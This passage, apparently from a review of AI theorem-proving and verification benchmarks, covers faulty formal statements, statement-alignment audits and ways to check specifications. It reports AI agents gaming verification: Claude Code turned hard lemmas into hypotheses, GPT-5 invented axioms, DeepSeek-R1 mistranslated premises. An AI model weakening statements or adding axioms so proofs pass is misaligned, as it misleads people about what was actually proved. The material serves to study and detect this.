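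The other findings are warnings. Many concern operations that Lean defines in unexpected ways. Dividing by zero gives 0, for example, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. Such an expression is harmless if the problem rules out the unexpected case elsewhere.

Neither total is an error rate, and the audit can count the same fault several times because it covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F. Half of the 398 certified faults are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

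Faulty statements can lower or raise scores. The researchers corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove as written. Two small provers had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterward, the one from the DeepSeek family solved three and the one from the Kimina family solved two. Weak statements raise scores. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, pass rates fell after people repaired formal statements that were easier than the original problems.

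A prover can benefit from a weak statement without altering it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 from a database of Paul Erdős's open questions. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the translated specifications in their own benchmark and found that a handful had trivial solutions, in some cases because the human-written original was incomplete.

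### What an alignment score can show

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, ICML 2026) audited 635 published solutions to miniF2F, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. All passed a kernel-level check, with no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard ones and those for native evaluation. Under a stricter rule that also forbids native evaluation, 11 of the Kimina proofs failed. The clean result for DeepSeek fits with its earlier removal of the one proof that exploited a Lean bug. A third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no proofs to audit because its "released proofs" were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

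The audit also scored how closely each formal statement matched the informal problem, and flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items from the test half of miniF2F as misaligned. The score comes from a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. This is a poor way to find weakened statements, because changing "at least 0" to "at least 1" can ruin a theorem while leaving its topic and nearly all its wording the same. A correct formal statement can also be flagged because it looks unlike the English, and the share flagged depends on the cut-off the researchers chose.

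The 15.2% is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts found by hand in another project. This is mildly reassuring about the total, but it doesn't show that the score flags the right statements. If two methods each flagged 15% of the statements independently, both would flag only about 2% of them. Even if every flag were right, the fault would be in the miniF2F benchmark, which supplied the statements that the provers had to prove.

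### Textbook mathematics that agents formalized

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied statements that agents wrote themselves while translating part of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations into Lean. A language model then judged whether each Lean statement implied the textbook's version. The researchers applied the same test to two earlier projects by other teams.

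| Project | Subject | Statements judged | Judged to diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath, the researchers' own | Numerical analysis | 95 | 42% |
| M2F | Analysis | 1,864 | 25% |
| RepoProver | Algebraic combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% |

The paper's summary table lists no `sorry` and no added axioms for OpenMath, although the text mentions 12 statements with unfinished proofs. Either way, unfinished proofs can't explain the 42%, because the judge received only the statements.

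Two of the researchers reviewed 20 of the OpenMath verdicts. They agreed with all ten "acceptable" verdicts and eight of the ten "divergent" ones. If the judge is wrong about one divergent verdict in five, the true share of divergent statements is nearer 34%, though ten verdicts are too few for a precise correction. Both errors involved a normal Lean convention. In the textbook, a matrix is stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes that constant as an input, which the judge wrongly treated as an extra assumption.

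The confirmed divergences followed three patterns. Some Lean statements covered only part of a definition or theorem. Others added hypotheses that the textbook doesn't have. In one case, the textbook states a result for matrices of any size *n*, but the agent proved it only for *n* = 1 to 7, in seven separate theorems that are each correct.

The differences between projects are harder to interpret. Meek and colleagues suggest that OpenMath did worst because Mathlib contains little numerical analysis, so the agents had to write more definitions from scratch. But the projects also used different agents. For nearly all of M2F's statements, the judge compared the Lean code with M2F's own description of it rather than with the original book, so the 25% mostly measures whether M2F's code matches its comments.

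### Whether closed hatches lead to weaker statements

An agent that can't use `sorry` or add an axiom might weaken the statement instead. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. To test it directly, researchers could give the same agent the same informal theorems with escape hatches allowed and with them blocked, then have experts compare the formal statements without knowing which condition produced them.

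The closest evidence comes from one project, described in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026). Ilin supervised Claude Code for ten days as it formalized a new theorem about charged plasma. When a lemma was hard, the agent tended to make it a hypothesis of the main theorem, so the lemma no longer needed a proof. The number of `sorry` placeholders stayed low, but by the fourth day the theorem had 42 hypotheses. Ilin repeatedly told the agent to leave a `sorry` for a missing lemma instead of assuming it, and the finished theorem has 12 hypotheses, all with a physical meaning.

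This shows that a coding agent will weaken a statement without being asked. It doesn't show that blocking an escape hatch caused the weakening, because `sorry` was available throughout and Ilin preferred it. The OpenMath pipeline did restrict `sorry`, by limiting increases in the total count, and added hypotheses were among its recurring faults. But Meek and colleagues didn't run the pipeline without the limit, so the restriction may not have caused the added hypotheses.

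*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested a related behavior on logic problems in which a model translates English premises into Lean and then proves a conclusion. When models did both steps at once, they rarely distorted the premises to make the proof easier, even under conditions designed to encourage it. When the steps were separate, GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof, while DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises beforehand. Comparing the two steps exposed GPT-5's axioms, but a model reviewer didn't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations. The form of cheating can therefore depend on the workflow, though the study did not test the effect of closing an escape hatch.

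Some developers already assume the shift will happen. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write Dafny specifications, with no reward for a program that contains `assume`, `ensures true` or `requires false`. The stated reason is that an empty specification that verifies could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails. This incentive is plausible and arises in the same way as the incentive to use escape hatches, but how strongly models respond to it is unknown.

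### Checking the statement

The most reliable remedy is for a person to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) explains that proved helper lemmas don't need this review. For the Riemann hypothesis, that reduces the reading from 175,187 files to a few lines in Mathlib.

Reading those lines well takes expertise. Ilin's theorem contained a symbol that he took to mean "infinitely differentiable", but in Mathlib it means "analytic", a stronger condition. Neither he nor the agent noticed in ten days. After the announcement, a Mathlib maintainer who had checked only that line spotted the error. In an example from Mickus and Petkevičius, an agent wrote `12 ^ (1 / 7)` for the seventh root of 12. Lean interpreted 1 / 7 as division of natural numbers, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 1. A short statement is also little help to a reader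 if it depends on dozens of new definitions, as statements in research mathematics often do.

A mechanical check for contradictory hypotheses is to prove that at least one example satisfies them all. Ilin added such a proof, using the plasma's known equilibrium state as the example. The false theorem about periods would fail this test because no example satisfies its hypotheses. But the test doesn't detect hypotheses that are too narrow. Mickus and Petkevičius illustrate these with the rule that the square root of *ab* is at most the average of *a* and *b*. The rule holds for all non-negative numbers, but an agent could state it only for numbers of at least 1. The pair 1 and 1 satisfies the narrower hypotheses, so the weakened theorem passes the test.

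A team can test a program's specification like code, by giving it outputs known to be right or wrong. With the input [3, 1, 2], a sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject both [] and [1, 2, 2]. The weak version above accepts all three. VeriContest, one of the Rust benchmarks that Vempaty and colleagues used, does this kind of testing by turning the postcondition into a program and running it on test cases. Such tests can find only the omissions that somebody thought to test for.

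*DafnyCert* (2026) presents a tool that needs no such list. The tool tries to prove that a specification allows at most one output for each input. If the proof fails, it makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that still verify, and runs them to look for evidence that the specification is weak. The sorting specification would fail this check because it allows any ordered list. But some good specifications also allow several outputs, such as one that accepts any shortest route between two towns. And a useless sorting specification that requires an empty list for every input allows exactly one output.

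A model can also review the statements, but published results vary widely. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on comparing 98 definitions and theorems from papers with their Lean versions. When the system used Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgements, 17.9% of its reports that a result was fully formalized were wrong. With GPT-6 Sol, none were wrong, but the system recognized only 52.4% of the results that really were fully formalized. Only seven results were fully formalized, so the percentages are rough.

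Model reviewers are less reliable on harder mathematics. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model judged 84.5% of statements correctly overall, but on 143 graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 as unfaithful and only 40 of those flags were correct. Flags backed by evidence that Lean's kernel had checked, such as a proof that a statement is false, were right in seven of eight cases, but this check missed most of the faults. A team can use a model's flags to decide which statements an expert should read first, but a person should also read unflagged statements if anything important depends on them. Venturim and colleagues advise that a person confirm every result their system reports as formalized.
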